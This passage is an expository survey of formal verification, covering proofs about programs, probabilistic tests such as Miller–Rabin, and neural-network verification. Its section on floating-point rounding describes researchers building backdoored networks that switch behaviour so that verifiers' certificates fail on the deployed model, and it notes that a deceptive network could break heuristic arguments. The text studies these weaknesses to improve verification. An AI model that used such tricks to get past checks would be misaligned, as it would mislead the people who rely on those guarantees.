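An experiment in April 2026 tested how much these remaining parts matter. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, in Lean and proved parts of it correct. One of its main theorems is that for any data smaller than one gigabyte,

$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(\text{data}, \text{level})) = \text{data}.$$

On its own, this theorem would be as weak as "the output is in order", because two functions that return their input unchanged also satisfy it. lean-zip also includes proofs about the compression format.

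*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent searched the program for bugs, mainly by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. The experimenter had removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't give up on code it knew to be verified. After 105,823,818 runs, the agent had found two bugs, neither of them in the verified code.

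The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes of memory, but computed this sum with 64-bit numbers, which wrap around to 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. For n = 2⁶⁴ − 1 it therefore reserved only 23 bytes and could then write past the end of them. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the bug, which affected every version of Lean up to then.

The other bug was in lean-zip's archive parser, which no theorem covered. The parser read the size of the compressed data from the file and tried to reserve that much memory without checking that size against the file's actual length. A tiny file with a stated compressed size of several exabytes crashed the program.

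This is encouraging, but the theorems only partly explain it. The tools mostly looked for crashes and memory errors, and Lean prevents most memory errors in any program written in it, verified or not. Even the unverified parser had no memory error of its own. A better test of the proofs would have compared lean-zip's output with that of the original zlib on the same inputs.

### Distributed systems, seL4 and CompCert

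*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that coordinate several computers over a network. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading code and testing, including some that crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients. Most were at the boundary between verified and unverified code, where the proofs relied on assumptions about files, the network or the operating system. A few were in specifications and verification tools, and none was in the verified protocols. The researchers then built a toolkit for testing these boundaries that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

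Some projects publish their assumptions, so users can see where such bugs might be. seL4 is a small operating system kernel with a proof that its C code matches an abstract model of what the kernel should do. The proof assumes that the hardware works, that the kernel's assembly and start-up code are correct, and that the kernel manages the processor's caches properly. It also assumes that devices that can write directly to memory are switched off or trusted. Another proof, that information can't leak between programs, doesn't cover leaks through timing. For some processors, a further proof shows that the compiled program matches the C code, so users don't have to trust the C compiler.

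CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the assembly code it produces behaves as the source program allows. The guarantee doesn't apply to source programs with undefined behaviour, such as reading past the end of an array. Users also have to trust CompCert's formal definitions of C and of the processor's instructions, the assembler and linker that process its output, and the software that turned the verified compiler into an executable program. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* cites a 2011 study that used the tool Csmith to test compilers with randomly generated programs. The study found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimization passes.

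These studies consistently found bugs outside what had been proved. That makes a list of assumptions a useful guide to where to test.

### The 1979 case against program proofs

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that program verification could never earn the trust that mathematicians place in theorems. In their account, a written proof is only the beginning. Other mathematicians read it, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the theorem in their own work, and mistakes come to light along the way. Proofs about programs are long and dull, so nobody would do any of this, and a computer's announcement that a program is "verified" would be no substitute. They also expected specifications of real systems to be about as complicated as the programs, and small changes to a program to require a new proof. (James Fetzer's later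 objection, that no proof can guarantee how a physical machine behaves, is a separate one.)

The part of the argument about unread proofs has not held up well. Nobody needs to read the proof obligations for a sorting function if a reliable program can check them. The errors found in the studies above were outside the verified parts. The social process still matters for the checker, but thousands of people use the same checker, so it gets far more scrutiny than a proof of any single program would.

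The argument about specifications has held up much better. *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods* comes from Galois, a company that does verification projects for clients. Its author has not read seL4's abstract model in detail and guesses that most of the kernel's users haven't either. When Galois verified parts of AWS LibCrypto, Amazon's cryptography library, it listed 30 or 40 caveats about what the proofs mean. In the author's experience, such caveats get lost as engineers explain a result to managers, who explain it to the press office, until the company announces that its system has no bugs.

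Small changes can also still take a lot of work. Galois proved the main LibCrypto theorems for fixed key sizes and then for keys of any size, and the second version took nearly as much work as the first. Language models may reduce this work, and DafnyBench already tests whether they can restore missing parts of a proof. But the program stays the same in that benchmark, and none of the other benchmarks described here measures how well a model updates a proof after the code changes.

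## Checks that rely on random sampling

The agent that fuzzed lean-zip ran it on more than 105 million generated inputs, but nobody can say how likely those runs were to expose an existing bug. For some random tests, this probability can be calculated because a theorem shows how many of the possible samples would reveal an error. The best-known example tests whether a number is prime.

### The Miller–Rabin test

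Encryption systems need prime numbers with hundreds of digits, and trying every possible divisor of such a number would take far too long. In 1976 Gary Miller found a much faster way to expose composite numbers, which are products of smaller ones. Rabin (1980), in *Probabilistic Algorithm for Testing Primality*, turned it into a random test. For an odd number n, one round of the simplified version works like this:

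1. Halve n − 1 until the result is odd. This gives n − 1 = 2ˢ·m with m odd.
2. Pick a random whole number b from 1 to n − 1, called the base.
3. Compute the remainder of bᵐ after division by n. Then square it and take the remainder again, s times in all. The last result is the remainder of bⁿ⁻¹.
4. Declare n composite if the last remainder isn't 1, or if some remainder is 1 and the one before it is neither 1 nor n − 1. Otherwise n passes the round.

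A prime n always passes the test. By a theorem of Fermat, bⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by n if n is prime. If x² also leaves remainder 1, then n divides (x − 1)(x + 1), so a prime n must divide one of the two factors, which makes x either 1 or n − 1. If either condition fails for a base, n is composite, and Rabin calls that base a witness.

Take n = 561, where n − 1 = 2⁴·35. With b = 2 the remainders are 263, 166, 67, 1 and 1. The last one is 1, so Fermat's theorem alone doesn't expose 561, and the same is true for every base that shares no factor with it. But the first 1 comes after 67, so 561 is composite. (It is 3 × 11 × 17.)

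Rabin proved that if n is composite and greater than 4, at least three quarters of the possible bases are witnesses. The probability that a random base is not a witness is therefore at most 1/4, and the probability that none of k independent random bases is a witness is at most 4⁻ᵏ, which is about 9 × 10⁻¹³ for k = 20.

The bound holds for each composite number, but only if the bases are chosen at random. *Primality Testing Revisited* cites a 29-digit composite number that passes the test for every base in a fixed set. For small numbers, fixed bases can be better than random ones because they can rule out error. According to PrimePages' *Finding primes & proving primality*, testing with bases 2, 3 and 5 correctly determines whether n is prime for every n below 25,326,001.

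### How likely a number that passed is to be prime

It is tempting to conclude that a number which passes 20 rounds has a 9 × 10⁻¹³ chance of being composite. But 4⁻ᵏ limits how often a composite number passes, and the share of composites among the numbers that pass also depends on how many composites someone tested. If a share p of the tested numbers are prime and each composite passes with probability q, that share is

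$$\frac{(1-p)\,q}{(1-p)\,q+p}.$$

This is the same arithmetic that made a judge's rejections less informative as translators improved.

About one in 347 odd numbers with 1,000 binary digits is prime. Suppose that every composite passed a round with probability exactly 1/4. Then composites would make up 99% of the numbers that pass one round, 25% of those that pass five, and about 3 in 10 billion of those that pass 20. The last figure is nearly 350 times the bound of (1/4)^20. If someone supplies a list with no primes, every number that passes is composite, regardless of the number of rounds.

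Rabin wrote that a number is either prime or not, so the error probability describes the procedure, which makes on average at most one mistake in 4ᵏ applications. Beauchemin, Brassard and colleagues (1988) point out in *The Generation of Random Numbers That Are Probably Prime* that this doesn't mean that on average at most one in 4ᵏ announcements of "this number is prime" is wrong, because Rabin's count includes the runs that correctly returned "composite". They think a user can in general say only that if the number is composite, an event of probability at most 4⁻ᵏ has occurred.

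Most composites pass a round with probability far below 1/4. Beauchemin and colleagues report that only 880 bases, about 2%, wrongly let 42,799 pass. For 79,003 the figure is close to 25%, so Rabin's bound can't be much lower. Damgård, Landrock and Pomerance (1993), in *Average case error estimates for the strong probable prime test*, studied a program that draws random odd numbers of a given length until one passes t rounds. *Further investigations with the strong probable prime test* completes a proof that the program returns a composite with probability at most 4⁻ᵗ, for any length of at least two binary digits. This result is much harder to prove than Rabin's bound, and it doesn't apply to a number that a stranger supplies.

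### Certificates for primes

When the test returns "composite", it gives a witness that anyone can check, but when it returns "prime", it gives only a list of bases that failed to be witnesses. In 1975 Vaughan Pratt used an older theorem of Édouard Lucas to show that every prime also has a short certificate. Lucas had proved that n is prime if there is a number a such that aⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by n, and a^((n−1)/q) leaves a different remainder for every prime q that divides n − 1.

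For n = 101, the primes dividing 100 are 2 and 5, and a = 2 works:

$$2^{100}\equiv 1,\qquad 2^{50}\equiv 100,\qquad 2^{20}\equiv 95 \pmod{101}.$$

If any power of 2 before the 100th left a remainder of 1, the first to do so would have an exponent that divides 50 or 20, and the last two calculations rule this out. The first 100 powers therefore leave 100 different remainders, which must be all the numbers from 1 to 100. No power of 2 shares a factor with 101, so none of these remainders does either, and 101 is prime.

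For a large n, the certificate contains the number a, the prime factors of n − 1, and a certificate for each of those factors. Checking it takes only arithmetic. Finding it can be hard because it requires factoring n − 1, but a program can search for a suitable a at random. Proving primality is very easy for some primes. If n has the form k·2ʲ + 1, with k odd and less than 2ʲ, then by Proth's theorem n is prime if a^((n−1)/2) leaves remainder n − 1 on division by n for even one a. When n is prime, about half of all choices of a work. Unlucky choices lengthen the search but can't produce a wrong answer, just as when a kernel checks a learned prover's proofs.

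A proof assistant that contains a proof of Lucas's theorem can check such a certificate and accept "n is prime" as a theorem. It can't accept the theorem from a record of 20 rounds of Miller–Rabin, which proves only that 20 particular numbers are not witnesses. A user could add the primality of n as an axiom on that basis, but if n were composite, the axiom would make every statement provable.

Rabin's bound is an ordinary theorem about counting: for every composite n above 4, at least 3(n − 1)/4 of the numbers from 1 to n − 1 are witnesses, so at most a fraction 4⁻ᵏ of all lists of k bases contain no witness. A kernel can check both statements, as it can other theorems about chance. Chance enters when someone applies the theorem to an actual run and assumes that the computer chose its bases independently and uniformly.

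### Polynomials and cryptographic proofs

Random sampling can also test whether two formulas describe the same polynomial. Multiplying out a product of 100 factors such as (x₁ + y₁)(x₂ + y₂)… would give 2¹⁰⁰ terms, so comparing expanded forms is impractical. A program can instead replace the variables with random numbers and compare the two values. If the values differ, so do the polynomials. If the polynomials differ but have degree at most d, and the program draws each number from a set of N values, the results agree with probability at most d/N. With one variable, this bound holds because a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots. For d = 100 and a trillion values, the chance of failing to detect a difference is at most 10⁻¹⁰. Nobody knows a general way to certify with a short record that two such formulas are equal, as can be done for primes.

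Many cryptographic proof systems rely on this test. They let someone who has run a long computation convince others of its result without making them repeat it. The prover encodes the steps of the computation as polynomials that satisfy an identity only if every step is correct. The prover commits to the polynomials by publishing a short value that makes it infeasible to change them later. The verifier chooses a random point only after this commitment and tests the identity there.

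The prover must commit to the polynomials before the random point is chosen, because a prover who knew the point could invent polynomials that agree only there. In versions without a live verifier, a hash function computes the point from the commitment, so a cheating prover can keep altering the commitment and trying again. An error probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ per attempt is too high against someone who can make 2⁵⁰ attempts, so designers have to aim for a much smaller one. Such systems typically also assume that nobody can break the hash function or the commitment, which no one has proved.

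### Computing a probability or estimating it

For many systems the question is how often something goes wrong. Suppose a device sends a message. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, loses the message with probability 0.09, in which case the device tries again, and crashes the device with probability 0.01. The probability x of an eventual crash satisfies

$$x = 0.01 + 0.09\,x, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\tfrac{1}{91}\approx 1.1\%.$$

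Probabilistic model checking does this for larger models. The model checker sets up an equation for every state the system can be in and solves the equations together. Apart from rounding, the answer is exact for the given model. The difficulty is the number of states. Forty devices with three states each have about 10¹⁹ joint states.

Statistical model checking simulates the model many times and counts. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic SystemC Models with Statistical Model Checking* (2017) describes the results as approximate, in exchange for handling larger systems with fewer resources. To know how many runs one needs, let p be the true probability of the event and p̂ its share among n independent runs. Hoeffding's inequality says that p̂ exceeds p by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2nε²), and the same holds for falling short by ε. Together,

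$$P\big(|\hat p-p|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

The right side is at most δ if 2nε² ≥ ln(2/δ), or

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶, ln(2,000,000) is about 14.51, and dividing by 0.0002 gives about 72,500 runs. The size of the model doesn't appear in the formula. Raising the confidence by lowering δ to 10⁻¹² takes only about twice as many runs, but increasing the precision by lowering ε to 0.001 takes a hundred times as many.

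Users have to fix n in advance. If they check the estimate after every run and stop when it seems favourable, they can be wrong more often than δ allows. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with probability 1 − δ, are all correct at once, so users can stop at any time. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) applies the idea to models that combine chance with choices.

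Sometimes even the model's transition probabilities are unknown. According to *What Are the Odds?* (2024), the usual method divides δ equally among the transitions and uses Hoeffding's inequality to get an interval for each. With 1,000 transitions, an overall δ of 10⁻⁶ and an ε of 0.01, this takes about 107,000 samples per transition. The same paper says the origin and correctness of the "Chen bound", another formula from the verification literature, are unclear. The statistical formula is therefore also part of the trusted base, and a proof assistant could check it.

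### Why rare failures are out of reach

An estimate with ε = 0.01 is of little use for the device above, because the possible error is about as large as the probability of a crash. If a failure occurs once in a billion runs, a sample of 72,500 runs will almost certainly include no failures. The estimate is then 0, give or take 0.01, which is correct but doesn't distinguish a very safe system from one that fails once in 200 runs.

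A tighter bound is possible when no run fails. A system with failure probability p completes n runs without failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). This is below 10⁻⁶ if p is more than about 13.8/n, so 72,500 clean runs rule out failure rates above roughly 1 in 5,000 at that level of confidence. Ruling out rates above one in a billion would take 13.8 billion clean runs, or 160 days at a millisecond each. With Hoeffding's formula and ε = 10⁻⁹, it would take over 200 million years at the same speed.

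Miller–Rabin needs only 20 samples because, by Rabin's theorem, a number has either no witnesses or a great many. Nothing similar holds for programs in general, and a program can easily be wrong on exactly one input out of 2⁶⁴. Importance sampling makes failures artificially frequent in a simulation and then gives each one less weight. This can save an enormous number of runs if the designers know how the failure comes about, but it may miss a failure they haven't thought of.

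### Whether a probabilistic proof is a proof

Mathematicians routinely use the Miller–Rabin test but don't accept it as proof that a number is prime. Fallis (2002), in *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, looks for a goal connected with knowledge that would explain this and finds none that satisfies him. Reliability doesn't explain it, because dividing n by every number up to √n counts as a deductive proof, yet for a large n it takes so many steps that a slip is more likely than an unlucky choice of bases. Rabin had already remarked that with 30 rounds, the test's chance of error is small compared with how often computers malfunction. Errors in deductive proofs are also not always easy to find later. The one in Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem went undiscovered for eleven years, whereas anyone who doubts the result of a primality test can draw more bases.

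Fallis grants that a correct deductive proof guarantees its conclusion, while a random test doesn't. He finds this difference unsatisfying as an explanation, because nobody can be sure of having carried out a long proof correctly. In *more on probabilistic proofs*, a mailing-list post, he says he is inclined to think that statements confirmed by random tests belong in the *Annals of Mathematics*.

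Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, thinks transferability is a relevant difference. A proof is transferable if an expert can become convinced just by considering its steps, without trusting the author. Suppose an author publishes 100 bases that are not witnesses for n. Even a composite n may have very many non-witnesses, so the list convinces only readers who believe that the author picked the bases at random. A fixed public list of bases doesn't solve the problem, because an author who can choose n could look for a composite that passes with that list. The 29-digit number above shows that such composites exist. Easwaran claims only that transferability describes what mathematicians accept, and leaves open whether they should insist on it.

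Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, replies that readers can run the test themselves with their own random bases, and that which bases the author used is a fact about the author's past, not part of the mathematics. Easwaran had anticipated this and answered that a second run is a different proof. Jackson objects that readers who fill the gaps in an ordinary proof don't all fill them in the same way either. Fallis also replies, in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, accepting that the community's goals matter but denying that transferability explains a complete rejection of probabilistic proofs.

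Hamami's *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge* defends the rejection differently. If 20 rounds let someone know that n is prime, they could deduce that each untested base is not a witness. But this would be like knowing before the draw that a lottery ticket will lose, merely because it is very unlikely to win, and most philosophers deny that anyone knows that. Hamami makes the mistake discussed above of treating 4⁻ᵏ as the chance that a verdict of "prime" is wrong, but the argument only needs the evidence to be strong and short of certain. A similar argument seems to apply to computer-checked proofs. Someone who knows a theorem because a kernel accepted it could deduce that no memory error corrupted the verdict, and the evidence for that is also largely that such an error is very unlikely.

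Jackson seems right about primality, where repeating the test takes a moment and a certificate usually makes the question unimportant anyway. Easwaran's worry about selection is more serious when repeating the check takes a long time. Few readers will repeat 72,500 simulations of a large system, and an author who ran several batches could report only the best one. The cryptographic proof systems suggest a remedy, in which the author publishes the model and the number of runs before a public source of random numbers supplies the seed. Readers still have to trust that source, but they can replay any run and compare the result with the author's.

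## Verifying systems that contain neural networks

A neural network is a short program. It multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to each sum, and repeats this layer by layer. But its behaviour depends almost entirely on the weights, which come from training and mean little to a reader. It is also hard to specify what the program should do. An image classifier has no equivalent of the one-line postcondition for a sorting function, because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a dog.

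### Local robustness

Researchers usually settle for a narrower property, local robustness: no input within a given distance of an example gets a different class from the example itself. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, define it roughly as follows. Let fᵢ(x) be the network's score for class i on input x, and let c be the class with the highest score on the example x*. The network is robust at x* up to distance ε if

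$$\text{for every } x \text{ with } \lVert x-x^*\rVert\le\varepsilon:\qquad f_c(x)\ge f_i(x)\ \text{ for every class } i.$$

For images, the distance is usually the largest change to any single colour value. With ε = 2/255, each value can move up or down by at most two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A small image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, so up to 5³⁰⁷² images lie within that distance, too many to test.

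A verifier returns "true", "false" or "unknown". It is sound if the property holds whenever it returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" whenever the property holds. A "false" result normally comes with a counterexample that anyone can run through the network, but a "true" result usually comes with nothing to check, as when an SMT solver returns only "unsatisfiable".

### Interval bounds and branching

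The simplest sound method passes intervals through the network instead of numbers. Take a neuron that computes ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. If x₁ lies in [0.4, 0.6] and x₂ in [0.2, 0.4], then 2x₁ lies in [0.8, 1.2], and

$$2x_1-x_2\in[0.8-0.4,\;1.2-0.2]=[0.4,\,1.0].$$

ReLU changes nothing here because the interval contains no negative numbers, so the neuron's output lies in [0.4, 1.0].

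These bounds are exact for one neuron, but they loosen in the next layer. Suppose a second neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), whose output lies in [0, 0.4], and the next layer computes y, the first output minus the second. Interval arithmetic gives y the range [0.4 − 0.4, 1.0 − 0] = [0, 1]. In fact y = (2x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = x₁, which lies in [0.4, 0.6]. The computed interval is five times too wide because interval arithmetic treats the two outputs as independent, although both depend on the same inputs. Its lower bound combines the first neuron's lowest value, which requires x₁ = 0.4, with the second's highest, which requires x₁ = 0.6. In a deep network such errors can build up until the bounds are useless.

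Branching tightens the bounds by splitting the problem into cases. Suppose we want to prove that y is at least 0.25. The interval [0, 1] is too wide to prove this, so we halve both input ranges, which gives four smaller boxes. For the two with x₁ in [0.5, 0.6], interval arithmetic gives y ≥ 0.3, which is enough. For the two with x₁ in [0.4, 0.5], it gives only y ≥ 0.2. Halving the ranges again splits these two boxes into eight, all of which give y ≥ 0.3, and this completes the proof.

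For an image, halving all 3,072 input ranges even once would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes. The best verifiers therefore use tighter bounds and usually split on neurons when there are many inputs. They carry linear expressions through the network, so in the example x₂ cancels and they find y = x₁ at once. The difficulty is a neuron whose input z may be negative or positive. If z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, one can use the lines

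$$\alpha z\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1,$$

and choose α to give the best final bound. With l = −1 and u = 1, the upper line gives 0.5 at z = 0, where the true value is 0. Treating z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0 as separate cases removes this gap, since ReLU is a straight line in each, but every such split can double the number of cases.

### What the competition's verifiers can settle

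The annual competition VNN-COMP runs verifiers on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 3,618 properties. The networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branching and runs on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 properties in the main track, or 94%.

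The table shows where verification is difficult. It gives α,β-CROWN's results on five sets of problems, as reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025).

| Problem set | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16 (images) | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |
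| TinyImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Small vision transformers (images) | 68,000–76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |

The ACAS Xu problems once took from seconds to days each, and some never finished. Three tools now settle all 186 within about two minutes each. The VGG16 result is less impressive than the network's size suggests, because some of the problems allow only a single pixel to change. The transformer set, by contrast, excludes problems that a basic method could already prove.

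A network may not be robust even if a verifier can check it quickly. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained image classifiers to be easy to certify. One trained with ε = 2/255 classified 83.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could certify only 66.0% as both correct and robust. For the same type of network trained with ε = 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Across six such networks, 5% of the problems were still unsettled after 1,000 seconds.

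### Wrong verdicts

The 2025 competition included SoundnessBench, a set of 50 properties that its designers had made false by planting hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN refuted all 50. NeuralSAT, the runner-up overall, wrongly reported 12 of them as proved, and CORA wrongly reported 18.

The main scoring rule gave points for these false proofs. A counterexample counted only if the input also violated the property on the organisers' computer, where rounding could differ from that on the machine that found it. With a tolerance of one millionth, the 30 claims counted as errors, and NeuralSAT's score on SoundnessBench fell from 84 to 0.

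Something similar happened on the CIFAR-100 set. The tool NNV reported proofs of 190 of the 200 properties and won under the main rule. α,β-CROWN refuted 29 of the same 200, so the two tools must have disagreed on at least 19, yet both received points for all these answers. With the tolerance, 19 of NNV's proofs counted as wrong. NNV probably used a method here that its developers intend for larger networks and describe as giving only probabilistic guarantees.

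Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample may no longer lie outside the permitted inputs. If the network's output misses the violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample gets full points, but the counterexample doesn't count against a tool that claimed a proof. Two tools can therefore still both earn points for contradictory answers. Ladner and colleagues list 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN, but these counts include missing counterexamples, so they don't show how many false properties a tool "proved". Agate had 955 incorrect results, at least partly because of a last-minute bug in how it wrote out counterexamples.

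Vibecheck, which its developers created with Claude Code in two months, came second in 2026. It settled 3,108 properties in the main track and isn't in the list of incorrect results. This is good evidence of quality, but of the same sort as a perfect score in the Lean Kernel Arena. A longer-term goal of the organisers is to require tools to produce a certificate, which is a checkable proof, whenever they claim that no counterexample exists. It would then matter much less who or what wrote a verifier.

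### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most verifiers prove a property of an idealised network that computes with real numbers. The deployed network uses limited-precision floating-point numbers and rounds after every operation. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that this difference can make a verifier's answers wrong in practice. For a trained network, they searched for inputs that violate the robustness claims of a complete verifier. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gives wrong results.

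The violations they found for the trained network were near synthetic images. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports a more direct failure, in which altered images change the network's answer even though they lie within the certified distance of an unmodified test image. It also cites findings that a proof about a floating-point network may not hold for a quantized version, which stores its numbers with fewer bits.

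A verifier can allow for its own rounding by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The result then holds for the real-number network, but Szász and colleagues prove that it may still not hold for the deployed one. The order of additions matters in floating-point arithmetic. In double precision,

$$(2^{53}+1)-2^{53}=0,\qquad (2^{53}-2^{53})+1=1,$$

because 2⁵³ + 1 needs one more binary digit than the format provides. A verifier that adds in the second order makes no rounding error and reports the interval [1, 1]. If the deployed network adds in the first order, it gets 0. On parallel hardware, the order can even change from one run to the next.

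An attacker can exploit rounding by including a neuron that computes a sum whose result depends on the order or precision of the computer's arithmetic. Later layers can then switch to different behaviour when the result is 0. Szász and colleagues built networks with backdoors of this kind, and every verifier they tested gave bounds that the deployed network violated. Computing the proof with more precision doesn't help, because the proof is still about the idealised network.

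For an honestly trained network, rounding errors are usually tiny, and an incorrect "true" is likely only when two class scores are almost equal. A verifier could require a safety margin larger than the rounding error from any order of operations. The backdoored networks would then fail to get a certificate, because sums with terms as large as 2⁵³ need an enormous margin, but some harmless networks would fail too. Szász and colleagues argue that a guarantee for the deployed network takes much more computation. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit, as an alternative.

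### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing builds a smoothed classifier from the network. This classifier runs the network on many copies of the input, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every value, and returns the most common class. The method doesn't require bounds on the network's layers, so it also works for very large networks.

Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets class A, and suppose p is above 1/2. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that the smoothed classifier returns A for every input within distance

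$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Distance here is the ordinary Euclidean one, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R about 1.16.

The formula comes from the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates A from the other classes. The noise stays on A's side with probability p, so the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) away. Moving the input a distance r straight towards it lowers the probability of A to

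$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above 1/2 as long as r < R. No other shape of boundary lets the probability fall faster.

The theorem is exact, but p is unknown. A lower bound on p has to be estimated by sampling, so each certificate holds only with a stated confidence. If all 1,000 noisy copies get class A, then p is at least 0.001^(1/1000), or about 0.993, with 99.9% confidence. For σ = 0.5 this gives a radius of 1.23. The same result with 100,000 copies would raise the radius only to 1.91. At this confidence level, up to ten in 10,000 certificates could on average rest on a lower bound above the true p.

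The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, which has to sample again for each prediction. Within a radius of 1.16, an attacker who spreads the change evenly over the 3,072 values of a small image can move each value by only about 2% of its range.

### Learned certificates for control systems

When a network controls a machine, each output affects the next input. VNN-COMP mostly covers networks on their own, while a sister competition, which Sasaki (2026) describes, covers the whole loop of network and machine. Proving something about such a loop requires a function that plays the same role as a loop invariant.

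A barrier function B assigns a number to every state of the system. It is at most 0 in every starting state and positive in every unsafe state, and whenever it is at most 0, it is still at most 0 one step later, so the system can never reach an unsafe state. A Lyapunov function V shows that the system settles at a target. It is 0 at the target, and everywhere else it is positive and falls with every step.

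For example, let x be a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane, negative on the left and positive on the right. Without steering, each step turns x into 1.2x, so the vehicle drifts away. With a controller that subtracts 0.7x, each step turns x into 0.5x instead. The function V(x) = |x| then halves with every step, which proves that the vehicle returns to the centre. V is itself a small neural network, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

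For complicated systems, people train a network to serve as V or B and then have a verifier check the conditions in every state of some region. If the verifier finds a state where a condition fails, they add it to the training data, retrain the network and check again. As in proof search, a bad proposal wastes time but can't lead to a false guarantee if the verifier is sound. The conditions cover a whole region of states, whereas local robustness covers only the surroundings of a few examples.

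So far this works for small systems. One VNN-COMP problem set contains certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. In 2025 α,β-CROWN proved six of these certificates valid and refuted the other six. On another set, about a Lyapunov function for a simplified drone, α,β-CROWN proved 68 of 80 properties and refuted 12. Each property covers a ring of states with c₁ < V(x) < c₂, which excludes the target. This exclusion is probably necessary, because the decrease in V shrinks to zero at the target and even slightly loose bounds would make the proof fail.

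The drone proofs also have the limitation, acknowledged by their designers, that they apply only to an approximation of the drone's equations of motion. To simplify the problem, the designers replaced those equations with a small network trained to approximate them.

### Proofs about transformers

Transformers, the networks behind language models, are harder to verify because their attention layers multiply computed values by each other. The two vision transformers in the 2025 table have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced the usual normalisation step with a simpler one. Even so, the best tool left 75 of 200 properties unsettled at ε = 1/255. Current language models are far larger, with billions of parameters. Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 preprint by NeuralSAT's developers that works towards verifying large GPT models.

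*Compact Proofs*, published by Jason Gross and colleagues in 2024, takes a different approach. They trained very small transformers to pick the largest number in a short list and proved lower bounds on accuracy over all possible lists. Running the network on every list is also a proof, and it gives the exact accuracy, but its cost grows exponentially with the length of the list. A shorter proof has to use an understanding of how the weights produce the answer. They found that such proofs are possible, that they usually give weaker bounds, and that a better understanding of the network improves the bounds. (The proofs are numerical calculations in ordinary machine-learning software. No proof assistant checks them.)

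Researchers disagree about whether this can ever work for useful models. Sceptics consider the result close to negative. Even for a toy task, the computation required by the shorter proofs grew almost as the cube of the network's width, so a network 100 times as wide would need nearly a million times as much. No one knows how to state most of what people want from a language model as a formal property, either. Some sceptics would rather leave the model unverified and require proofs of the code it writes.

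Trained weights also contain noise, many small irregularities that no explanation accounts for, and a proof must assume that the resulting errors all go in the worst direction. If there are 10,000 errors of equal size, the worst-case total is 10,000 times one error, but with random signs they typically add up to about 100 times one error. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, has therefore proposed heuristic arguments, which treat unexplained parts of a network as random. Such an argument could give much more realistic estimates, but it would not be a proof, and a network built to deceive could violate the assumption of randomness.

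The sceptics seem to have the better case on complete proofs about large language models, at least with present methods. Their case is less clear for narrower properties, since the progress on ACAS Xu shows that better algorithms and hardware can achieve a lot on a fixed problem.

### What local robustness leaves out

Local robustness requires a network's answer to stay the same when the input changes slightly, but the answer need not be correct. A network that classifies every image as a dog is therefore perfectly robust. For this reason, Kaulen's certified accuracy counts an image only if the network is proved robust around it and also classifies it correctly. Each proof still covers only the inputs near one labelled example, and not the next image the camera takes, which has no label.

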